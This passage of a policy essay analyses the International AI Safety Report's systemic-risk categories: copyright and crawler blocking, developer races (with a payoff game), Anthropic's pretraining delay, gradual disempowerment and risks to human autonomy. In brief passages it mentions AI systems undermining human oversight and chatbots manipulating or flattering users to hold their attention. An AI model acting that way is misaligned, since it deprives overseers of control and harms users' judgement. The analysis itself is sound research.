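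In the United States, the legality of training AI on copyrighted work depends largely on "fair use", a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. A judge found in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on copyrighted books but had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. In July 2026 another judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That September, in the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, a court found that the legal research company Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the matter an "ordinary copyright case". The ruling did not concern generative AI, and in early November the New York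 Times' case against OpenAI was still undecided (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Anthropic could probably have avoided its liability by buying the books, a decision it could have made alone. Developers face some structural pressure in such cases, since one that pays for its data competes with others that may not. As with the Uber crash, this pressure helps to explain the misconduct but does not make the risk itself structural. Whether the risk counts as structural could change with the law, however. If courts decide that training on copyrighted works is generally lawful, authors will often have nobody to sue when AI competes with their books, and their losses will look much like those of other workers whom AI replaces.

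The other main problem described in the copyright section is that websites are restricting crawlers, the programs that automatically copy web pages. Websites used to have good reason to admit crawlers because search engines sent them readers. An AI developer's crawler may copy the same pages to train a product that answers readers' questions directly, so they never visit the site. A site can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it. The International AI Safety Report said that sites unsure whether AI developers would respect their wishes had been putting up more barriers since May 2024.

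Many websites now block AI crawlers. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026, found that nearly 40% of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but there is other evidence of the trend. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and admit only crawlers they have approved. Techdirt notes that bots can also overload servers and even take sites offline, which gives some sites a more basic reason to block them. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes the strain that AI's demand for data puts on free encyclopedias, software collections and open science archives, which volunteers, librarians and researchers built over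 30 years.

Much of the harm falls on people outside the dispute. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted by Techdirt. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. Academic researchers, price-comparison sites and accessibility tools also depend on crawlers. The International AI Safety Report calls such effects "negative externalities" and warns that they may persist even after the lawsuits end. A large AI company can buy licences or build a crawler that gets past the barriers, while a university whose crawler obeys the restrictions is shut out. The barriers may also make it harder for poorer regions to build their own AI, which would add to the research divide and to market concentration.

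This is the clearest structural risk under the three headings, and the January 2025 edition explains it fairly well. Each publisher takes a reasonable step to protect its income, and the web becomes less useful to everyone else. One newspaper reopening its site would do little for a historian who needs hundreds, and publishers would still distrust other AI companies if one stopped crawling. The one-agent test is less clear for local news, because five large chains own many of the 340 sites and any one of them could reopen a good number. That chain would then risk having its work copied while its competitors stayed protected. A lasting remedy would probably need an enforceable standard for crawlers, or automatic licensing that small publishers and developers could both afford.

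Fear of lawsuits has also made developers more secretive about their training data, so outside researchers find it harder to work out why a model is biased or whether it might reveal private information. A developer that published a full list of its training data would give copyright owners evidence to use against it, while rivals that kept theirs secret would face less legal risk. Requiring every developer to disclose its data would remove this disadvantage.

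### One subject, several causes

The four criteria give different verdicts within each heading:

| Harm | Possible without misuse or malfunction? | Does AI change incentives or circumstances? | Does most of the risk survive a change by one agent? | Is the remedy collective? | Does the 2025 edition explain the incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: global emissions | Yes | Partly, cheaper AI encourages more use, but the externality is older | Yes | Yes, such as a carbon price | Partly, through the rebound effect |
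| Environment: local strain on water | Yes | Partly, it makes building data centres more profitable | Not where one data centre causes it | Partly, through planning rules | Hardly |
| Privacy: leaks | No | Hardly | No, the developer can prevent many of them | Partly, through security rules | No |
| Privacy: hostile inference | No | Yes, snooping becomes cheaper | Yes, there are many snoops | Partly, through policing | No |
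| Privacy: routine collection and sale | Yes | Yes, it rewards companies that use more data | Yes | Yes, through privacy law | Hardly |
| Copyright: infringement | Mostly no | Partly, it makes copied works more valuable | Partly, since rivals may go on copying | Partly, though courts can settle each dispute | Hardly |
| Copyright: websites closing to crawlers | Yes | Yes, open publishing becomes riskier | Mostly | Yes, through common standards or licensing | Yes |

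Routine data collection and the closing of websites meet all four criteria, and global emissions nearly meet them. The other harms fail at least one criterion, usually because they require a malfunction or someone's misconduct.

The mixture comes from how the International AI Safety Report sorts its risks. Malicious use and malfunctions are causes, while the entries under systemic risks are mostly topics, so some harms fit in two categories. The report discusses non-consensual deepfakes under both malicious use and privacy. A chatbot that reveals a patient's records has malfunctioned, but the report classifies the risk as systemic because it concerns privacy.

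A risk's subject alone is a poor guide to its remedy. A regulator who pays for better privacy filters may prevent leaks, but the ten insurers will still have the same reason to read their customers' posts. Similarly, awarding damages to an author will not persuade a local newspaper to give the Internet Archive access again. Sorting by subject is still convenient for governments, which have environment ministries and data protection authorities but no departments dedicated to incentives. It also avoids arguments about which cause matters most.

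## Competition and races: risk factors instead of risks

The International AI Safety Report discusses incentives mostly outside its list of risks. The structural risks on that list, such as job losses and websites blocking crawlers, arise because AI changes people's incentives. Races between AI developers belong to the other half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, in which existing pressures shape the technology. The report treats these races as risk factors instead of risks.

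### From risk factor to market failure

The interim edition of May 2024 closed its chapter on risks with four "cross-cutting societal risk factors":

- Developers who compete for market share may have little reason to invest in safety.
- Regulators struggle to keep pace with the technology.
- Courts may find it hard to decide who is liable for harm, because outsiders can't see how AI systems reach their decisions.
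- Nobody can easily track how people train, deploy and use general-purpose AI.

Competition is the only risk factor that is mainly a matter of incentives. The interim edition explained it with the same cost advantages that lead to market concentration. A company that gets ahead may capture most of the market, so every company has a strong reason to hurry. Because safety testing takes time, a developer that adopted strict standards by itself might fall behind. Governments could end up in a similar position if they compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules. This reasoning is very close to that behind the one-agent test.

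In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report moved this material to its chapter on managing risk and renamed the factors "societal challenges". It discussed the tracking problem under liability and added the concern that some companies could become too important to fail. If hospitals and banks can't do without a company's models, its managers may expect the government to rescue the company, and so take bigger risks.

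That edition also gave more evidence about races. Economic theory and studies of other industries suggest that firms with high upfront costs and low costs per customer tend to spend too little on safety when they compete fiercely. Some early airlines, for instance, skimped on safety procedures to keep ticket prices down. Many harms from AI also fall on outsiders or appear long after the decision that caused them, which further weakens firms' incentive to spend on safety.

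Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, and that a company that releases dangerous models may lose its users' trust. Evidence is mixed on whether companies behave recklessly when they expect to be rescued. The comparison with airlines probably understates the problem in one respect, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while an AI system may harm people who have never used it.

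By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report listed competition as one of ten challenges for risk management and gave it two paragraphs, under the heading "market failures". Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and that governments may hold back on safety measures if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Several developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there was little evidence on whether these would last.

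| Edition | Where competition appears | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Chapter on risks, as one of four societal risk factors | Races between companies, and between countries with lax rules |
| January 2025 | Chapter on risk management, as one of four societal challenges | Evidence from economics and aviation |
| February 2026 | Chapter on risk management, as one of ten challenges | Governments that hold back because they expect others to |

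Moving competition to a different chapter changes what it is supposed to explain. As a risk factor, competition helps to explain why a harm happens. The later editions discuss competition only after the chapter on risks, as a challenge for risk management, meaning an obstacle for the people trying to prevent harm.

### What a risk factor lacks

There is a good case for keeping races off the list of risks. The January 2025 edition defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a race harms nobody by itself. It makes harmful events more likely, such as the release of an untested model that helps criminals attack a power grid. A list that included both races and the harms they make more likely would count the same damage twice.

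Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same distinction between risks and risk factors in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as risks, and writes that a commercial race to the bottom "can make these risks more acute". The term "risk factor" also fits the structural causes of accidents like the Uber crash.

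In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give each listed risk its own section, with recent developments, gaps in the evidence and the main difficulties for policymakers. Because races are labelled a risk factor instead, they have no such section. A reader can find out what researchers know about AI systems that escape human control, but not how much of that danger comes from haste. Perhaps nobody knows, but a separate section would have made that gap much more obvious.

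The other problem is the remedies that the report covers. The interim edition covered only technical ways to reduce risk, though it called political, legal and social ones equally important. Engineers can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't assure its developer that a rival will do the same. The 2026 edition goes somewhat further and describes the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025. Each framework is one company's plan for its own models, and most such measures are voluntary, so they are vulnerable to the competitive pressure that the edition describes.

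### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or fast. The numbers below are invented, and the profits exclude any damage an accident would do to the public.

| | Developer B is careful | Developer B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3; accident risk 2% | A earns 1, B earns 4; accident risk 8% |
| **Developer A is fast** | A earns 4, B earns 1; accident risk 8% | A earns 2, B earns 2; accident risk 10% |

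A developer earns 1 more by being fast, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore choose to be fast. Each earns 2, and the accident risk is 10%. If neither had been fast, each would have earned 3, and the risk would have been 2%. The ten firms that automated too many tasks were in the same position.

If only one developer now becomes careful, its profit halves and its rival's doubles. The risk falls only from 10% to 8%. Four-fifths of the risk remains, so the race passes the one-agent test. If both become careful, the risk falls from 10% to 2% and both earn more.

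The result depends heavily on the 8% figure. If each developer added only its own risk, 1% when careful and 5% when fast, one developer's restraint would cut the total by two-fifths, to about 6%. A total of 8% makes sense if customers move to the fast developer, whose less safe model is then used for more of the work. Whether customers move matters less when there are many developers. If ten developers each added 1% when fast and 0.2% when careful, the restraint of one would lower the total by less than a percentage point, even if no customers moved.

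The starting point also matters. When both developers are careful, either can raise the risk from 2% to 8% by speeding up. Once they are racing, one company alone can do very little to end the race.

The International AI Safety Report would classify the accident as a malfunction, and a reader of the section on malfunctions would naturally look for better safeguards. Suppose new safeguards halved every risk in the table. Both developers would still have the same reason to be fast, so the risk would fall from 10% to 5%. A binding agreement to be careful would reduce the risk to 2% without any new technology, and the two measures together would reduce it to 1%.

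### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 one leading developer did slow down on its own, at least in part. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

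*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of such a lead.

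The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run is delayed. Lifland and his colleagues think the result is slightly too low.

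The estimate of two to three days rests on the assumption that Anthropic carries on with most of its work, so it shows mainly how little a partial pause does. The pattern resembles the race game, since the company makes a large sacrifice and has a small effect on everyone else, but in the game the careful developer achieves little because its rival carries on. A full stop by one company, which the estimate doesn't cover, might do more.

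The estimate is also about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how likely an accident is. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which was the stated purpose of the delay, it reduces one source of danger even if the date hardly moves.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effects of such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their figures are not independent of the project's.

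| Measure | Estimate by | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to the full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
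| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

A short wait that recurs with every model slows progress more than a single longer delay, because the lost time adds up. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might provide "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

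All these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes them as medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumed that the longer waits would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause than Amodei does, so it has some reason to emphasise how little the milder measures achieve. It still welcomed the waiting periods and called the 14-day version "non-negligible".

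### Restraint by example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that a company should act first because its good practices spread to others, rather than because of their direct effect. He calls this spread a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar influence.

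This is in effect a claim that the payoffs in the game are wrong. If careful developers attract better staff and more customers, and that advantage adds more than 1 to their payoff, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents his approach as a way to counteract it.

Suppose instead that an accident at either company would badly hurt both developers, lowering each one's payoff by 30, perhaps because governments would shut down both. When both are careful, each expects 3 − 0.02 × 30 = 2.4. A developer that speeds up alone expects only 4 − 0.08 × 30 = 1.6, so neither wants to do so. When both are fast, each expects 2 − 0.10 × 30 = −1, but a developer that slows down alone does even worse, at 1 − 0.08 × 30 = −1.4. Both situations are therefore stable, and a developer should slow down only if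 it expects the other to follow. A public, costly delay might create that expectation. In the original game, such a delay would not lead the rival to slow down, because the rival prefers to be fast even when it is certain that the other developer will be careful.

So the dispute is partly about how much an accident, or a reputation for carelessness, would harm the developers. Amodei's evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in believing that his company's example matters. He also admits that a company's example has more influence if the company leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds up the race it is trying to slow.

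One encouraging sign was a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). He suggested that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it usually falls as models improve.

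There is no evidence that Anthropic's delay led to this proposal. Pachocki was also asking for common limits, not committing OpenAI to slow down whatever its rivals do. The details of such limits would be difficult to work out. Pachocki raised the problem of comparing one company's figures with another's, and Larsen and colleagues warn that developers could game the measure.

People inside the companies seem to agree that no company can solve the problem alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. These tools would be partly technical, which slightly strengthens the case for technical research on races, because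 developers may be more willing to be careful if they can check that their rivals are being careful too.

Amodei also wants legislation. His September plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Anthropic has taken the first step but can't take the other two alone.

Amodei disagrees most sharply with the AI Futures Project about China. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. They think making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last.

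The United States might keep part of its lead over China even if it slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply to the claim that a country's restraint only helps its rival. It is a weaker defence of restraint by one company, since a Chinese developer could still learn from the models of that company's American competitors.

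### Military competition

In the two-developer game, competition makes an accident more likely, and accidents are on the report's list of risks. Competition can also do harm when every system works and nobody misuses it. In that case, calling competition a risk factor is unhelpful, because the list contains no risk that competition makes worse.

War between states is the clearest case. The interim edition left military uses of AI to other forums, and none of the three editions has a section on them. This was understandable, because diplomats already discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and a panel with members nominated by China, the United States and 28 other countries would probably have struggled to agree on a text about nuclear forces. Still, the decision removed the examples Zwetsloot and Dafoe had relied on most, including nuclear deterrence.

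The report still includes some competition between states. The 2026 edition describes governments that treat AI as economically and strategically important and fear that safety measures will slow them down. The concern there is too little care in developing AI, but a government that took every precaution with its AI could still frighten a neighbour into attacking first.

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether cyber attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, a question that was central to the 2019 argument about cyber operations. But they classify cyberattacks as malicious use, by criminals and by groups associated with states, whereas a government in the cybersecurity dilemma that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe may regard its own conduct as purely defensive.

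Excluding military uses therefore leaves out the races that are hardest to stop, because no legislature can require two nuclear powers to take precautions.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose their influence over society gradually, because letting AI decide is advantageous at each step. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill more of these roles more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

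In a hypothetical example, one lender lets an AI system approve loans in a second, while another has a manager review each of its system's decisions, which takes a day. Borrowers prefer the quick answer, so the slower lender drops the review. After a few years, its managers no longer know enough about lending to question the system. Both systems have done what their owners wanted. If one lender brought back human review, it would lose customers, and the other would carry on as before.

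Much the same could happen in ministries, newspapers and armies, and each change would make the next one easier. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers has more money for lobbying, and a government that no longer relies on those workers' taxes has less reason to resist the lobbying.

This scenario meets all four criteria for a structural risk. It requires no misuse or malfunction; AI changes people's incentives; one organisation's restraint would leave most of the risk in place; and a remedy such as mandatory human review would have to bind all competitors. But it doesn't fit any of the six systemic risks. The section on labour markets covers jobs and pay. The section on market concentration covers the power of a few companies, but in this scenario the people who run those companies may lose their influence as well.

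The closest match in the January 2025 edition is under loss of control. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions and oversight lapses. The passive form is the same quiet handover that the British discussion paper described in 2023. The edition classes both forms as malfunctions, but that category fits the passive form poorly, because people can stop checking a system when it works well.

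Bengio and colleagues kept loss of control among the malfunctions in 2026, and defined it as AI operating "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to pose this risk. Capability is a reasonable test for an AI that has to outwit its overseers, but people could start gradually handing over control much earlier, as soon as AI is cheap and good enough that a careful lender loses business.

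The January 2025 edition left this out partly because Bengio and his co-writers finished it on 5 December 2024, before the paper came out. Two of the paper's authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. That edition added a section on human autonomy, but the section mainly concerns individuals' ability to make their own choices, not people's collective control over their institutions. David Krueger, who had defended structural risk as a category in 2023, is also an author of the paper, whose subtitle describes the danger as "systemic".

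The argument is still largely theoretical, and it is hard to say what would count as early evidence for it. More automation isn't enough, since people have handed tasks to machines for centuries and mostly kept control of their governments. A fair objection is that people with reliable AI could ask it to warn them when they were losing influence, and then vote to stop the process. This might work if they acted while their votes still mattered. The warning would help the slower lender less, because it may understand the danger and still be unable to afford the manager.

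## What the 2026 edition kept and what it dropped

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers two systemic risks, down from six in the January 2025 edition. It kept the section on labour markets and added one on human autonomy. It no longer has sections on the research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy or copyright, or on bias, which the 2025 edition classed as a malfunction. The three categories of risk did not change.

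In the foreword, Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation" to focus on "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is therefore most useful. They add that a "narrower scope also ensures this Report complements other efforts", such as the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the Expert Advisory Panel helps to shape the scope, so its government-nominated members probably had a say in the cuts.

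Neither reason fully explains the new list. Over-trust in automated advice was a problem in aviation long before general-purpose AI, and a companion app doesn't need the most capable model. The cost and energy use of the largest models, however, come directly from work at the frontier. The UN panel also covers both topics the International AI Safety Report kept.

The timing is also a little awkward, because the 2026 edition left several topics to a UN panel that had not yet published anything. Planning for the edition ran from February to July 2025. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, although a 2024 UN agreement had prepared for it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the month the edition came out.

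The definition of systemic risk also changed. The January 2025 edition borrowed its wording from the AI Security Institute's grants programme. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy. The words "highly capable" bring the definition slightly closer to EU law, but the risk still comes from how widely people use AI, and neither version mentions incentives.

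### Where the missing topics went

A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues that the previous edition also addressed. The footnote doesn't mention the research divide or market concentration, but other chapters still cover parts of both.

| Topic | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
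| Human autonomy | Not on the list | Systemic risk |
| Global research divide | Systemic risk | No section; unequal use of AI comes up under labour, and the cost of training under risk management |
| Market concentration | Systemic risk | No section; competition between developers comes up under risk management |
| Single points of failure | Part of market concentration | A challenge for risk management |
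| Environment | Systemic risk | Outside the focus; energy comes up as a possible limit on AI progress |
| Privacy | Systemic risk | Outside the focus; government surveillance comes up as a possible side effect of defensive AI |
| Copyright | Systemic risk | Outside the focus; unlicensed training data comes up as something developers may conceal |

Bengio and colleagues kept more of the material on single points of failure than on any other systemic risk. They repeat the warning about shared faults and point out that repairing a model already in use disrupts the organisations that depend on it. They also raise a new concern, that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, ten banks using ten different models might still fail in the same way.

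The January 2025 edition used the cost of training to help explain why poorer countries could not build their own models. The 2026 edition uses it to explain why independent researchers can't replicate and check the companies' work. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. Similarly, they mention copyrighted data mainly because outsiders will find it harder to judge a model's safety if they don't know what it learned from.

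The 2026 edition thus treats several former risks as obstacles to managing other risks, as happened with races between developers a year earlier. The change may have confused even people close to the project. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" among the wider impacts that the edition reviews, but the edition has no section on the subject.

### Risks to human autonomy

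Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as self-rule, the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. One part of autonomy is authenticity, which means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. The other is agency, the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-control.

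Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job in another city. If a chatbot has manipulated her into wanting the job, her choice lacks authenticity. If she can't afford to refuse, she lacks agency. If she has relied on AI for so long that she can no longer compare two contracts, she lacks competence.

#### Loss of skill

People who delegate mental work to a machine may get worse at doing it themselves. Psychologists call this delegation "cognitive offloading". It frees time and attention for other things, so it isn't harmful in itself.

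The clearest evidence in the 2026 edition is a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was 6% lower three months after they began using AI support. Other changes over those months may have contributed to the drop, and it matters most if doctors sometimes have to work without the system. But it appeared after only three months, in trained professionals doing their ordinary work.

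Another study, with 666 participants, found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. Cognitive offloading appeared to explain the link. This is weaker evidence, because participants rated themselves, and because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues caution that the research is at an early stage.

#### Over-trust in automated advice

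Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it. Studies of older systems found that users missed problems the system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

The largest study that Bengio and colleagues describe is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer mistakes, but this is only a correlation because researchers can't randomly assign attitudes.

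Over-trust can also affect what people believe. In another study, participants wrote with the help of a chatbot that favoured certain opinions, and both their texts and their own views moved towards those opinions.

Making users think slowly before they accept an answer can reduce automation bias. Employers could also run "reliance drills", which test whether staff notice when the AI is wrong. But people often use AI to save effort, so they may resent a safeguard that requires some of that effort again.

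#### Reliance on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often in the role of a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for using one were enjoyment and curiosity, though some wanted company.

Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that the chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Lonely people may also be more likely to use them.

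OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. About 0.07%, or 490,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. The figures do not show whether ChatGPT caused these problems, made them worse or just attracted people who already had them.

#### Evidence from the UN panel's report

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that adds to this evidence. It describes a randomised experiment from 2025 in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with a standard chatbot, with a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or without AI.

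The standard chatbot raised students' practice results by 48% and the tutoring system by 127%. But students who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. The panel calls this an "illusion of competence". The tutoring system reduced the negative effect.

This experiment is better evidence about learning than the questionnaire, because the researchers assigned the tools and measured what students could do. It also suggests that much of the harm depends on how the tools are designed. The students were still learning a skill, though, so the experiment doesn't show that adults lose skills they already have.

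The panel is more alarmed about AI companions than Bengio and colleagues were in February. It reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It also describes court cases alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. These cases show how serious the harm might be, but not how common it is. The panel acknowledges that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as talking to a person.

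### Is the loss of autonomy structural?

The autonomy heading, like the privacy one, covers harms with different causes, so each harm needs to be judged separately, again by the four criteria for structural risk.

| Harm | Possible without misuse or malfunction? | Does AI change incentives or circumstances? | Does most of the risk survive a change by one agent? | Is the remedy collective? | Does the 2026 edition explain the incentives? |
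|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Yes | Yes, delegating saves time and effort | Only where people compete with others who delegate | Partly, through rules for exams and training | In passing |
| Over-trust in advice | No, the advice has to be wrong | Partly, checking takes up more of the remaining work | Partly, since an employer can redesign the task | Partly, through standards | Hardly |
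| Reliance on companions | Yes | Yes, developers profit from holding users' attention | Partly, since a large developer can protect its own users | Yes, through safety rules for all developers | Hardly |

People can often prevent loss of skill themselves. A hospital worried about its doctors' skills can have them examine some patients without AI. This takes time, but the hospital gets most of the benefit.

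Competition changes this. Suppose a school allows chatbots and ranks students by their homework. A student who would score 50 alone would score 74 with a chatbot, if it helps as much as the standard one did in Türkiye (50 × 1.48). A student who refuses to use it may learn more but will fall in the ranking, and refusing won't change what the other students do. If the school bases the ranking on a supervised exam instead, nobody has to choose between learning and a good grade. The homework case meets all four criteria.

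AI companions are harder to judge. The UN panel links chatbots' flattery to people's preference for answers that agree with them, and notes that flattery keeps conversations going. A developer that made its companion less flattering might therefore lose users to a rival. But if most users stayed, a company the size of OpenAI could help hundreds of thousands of people by itself.

The 2026 edition says little about such pressures. Its autonomy section mentions that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy AI before anyone has evaluated the effects, but it mostly describes how AI affects an individual user's mind. A user could become dependent on an AI companion even if nobody else had one, so this is an odd example of a risk from widespread deployment.

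Bengio and colleagues consider how individual losses might add up. If enough people lose the ability to judge AI's decisions, nobody may be able to oversee it in critical sectors. This is close to gradual disempowerment, but they call such possibilities "highly speculative" and give them only a few sentences.

The new list is less structural than the old one. Market power, the routine collection of personal data, and websites blocking crawlers all met the four criteria, but the 2026 edition dropped the sections that covered them. The section that replaced those meets the criteria only in some cases.

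### Societal resilience

The 2026 edition also has a section on societal resilience, which it defines as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Against an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, DNA suppliers could screen orders for dangerous sequences, health services could trace contacts and impose quarantines, and governments could stockpile vaccines and strengthen international biosecurity rules.

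Measures in one area can fail because of a weakness in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these measures would work against harms from AI. They also write that each company or agency has reason to spend too little on resilience, because the benefits are spread across society. Governments can change this with tax credits and purchasing commitments, or by making companies liable for harm.

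Known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes including technical work on resilience, but it is unclear from that figure how much will go to resilience. Bengio and colleagues also count as resilience funding the AI Security Institute's £4 million in grants for safeguarding societal systems, which came from the programme that supplied the old definition of systemic risk.

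Resilience is collective in that no single organisation can provide it. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted shared norms and institutions that would change the pressures on decision-makers, which most resilience measures don't do. In their avalanche analogy, a vaccine stockpile is like a rescue team, which may save many lives but doesn't make the slope less steep.

The difference shows in the example of the ten firms that automated too many tasks, where displaced workers recovered 30% of their lost income. If retraining and unemployment insurance, two of the measures in the edition, raised this to 60%, each automated task would reduce spending on the firms' products by 20 instead of 35, ignoring how the government pays for the measures. Acting separately, the firms would automate 68% of their tasks, slightly more than the 66.5% they automated before, compared with 50% if they decided together.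 The gap between the two would fall from 31.5 to 18 percentage points because automation would do less damage, but each firm would still have a reason to automate too much.

A few of the listed measures, which Bengio and colleagues present only as options, come closer to what the 2019 article asked for. Liability rules that bind every developer would make carelessness more expensive, and insurers could charge risky companies more. International biosecurity rules are also the kind of shared institution that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

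### The UN panel

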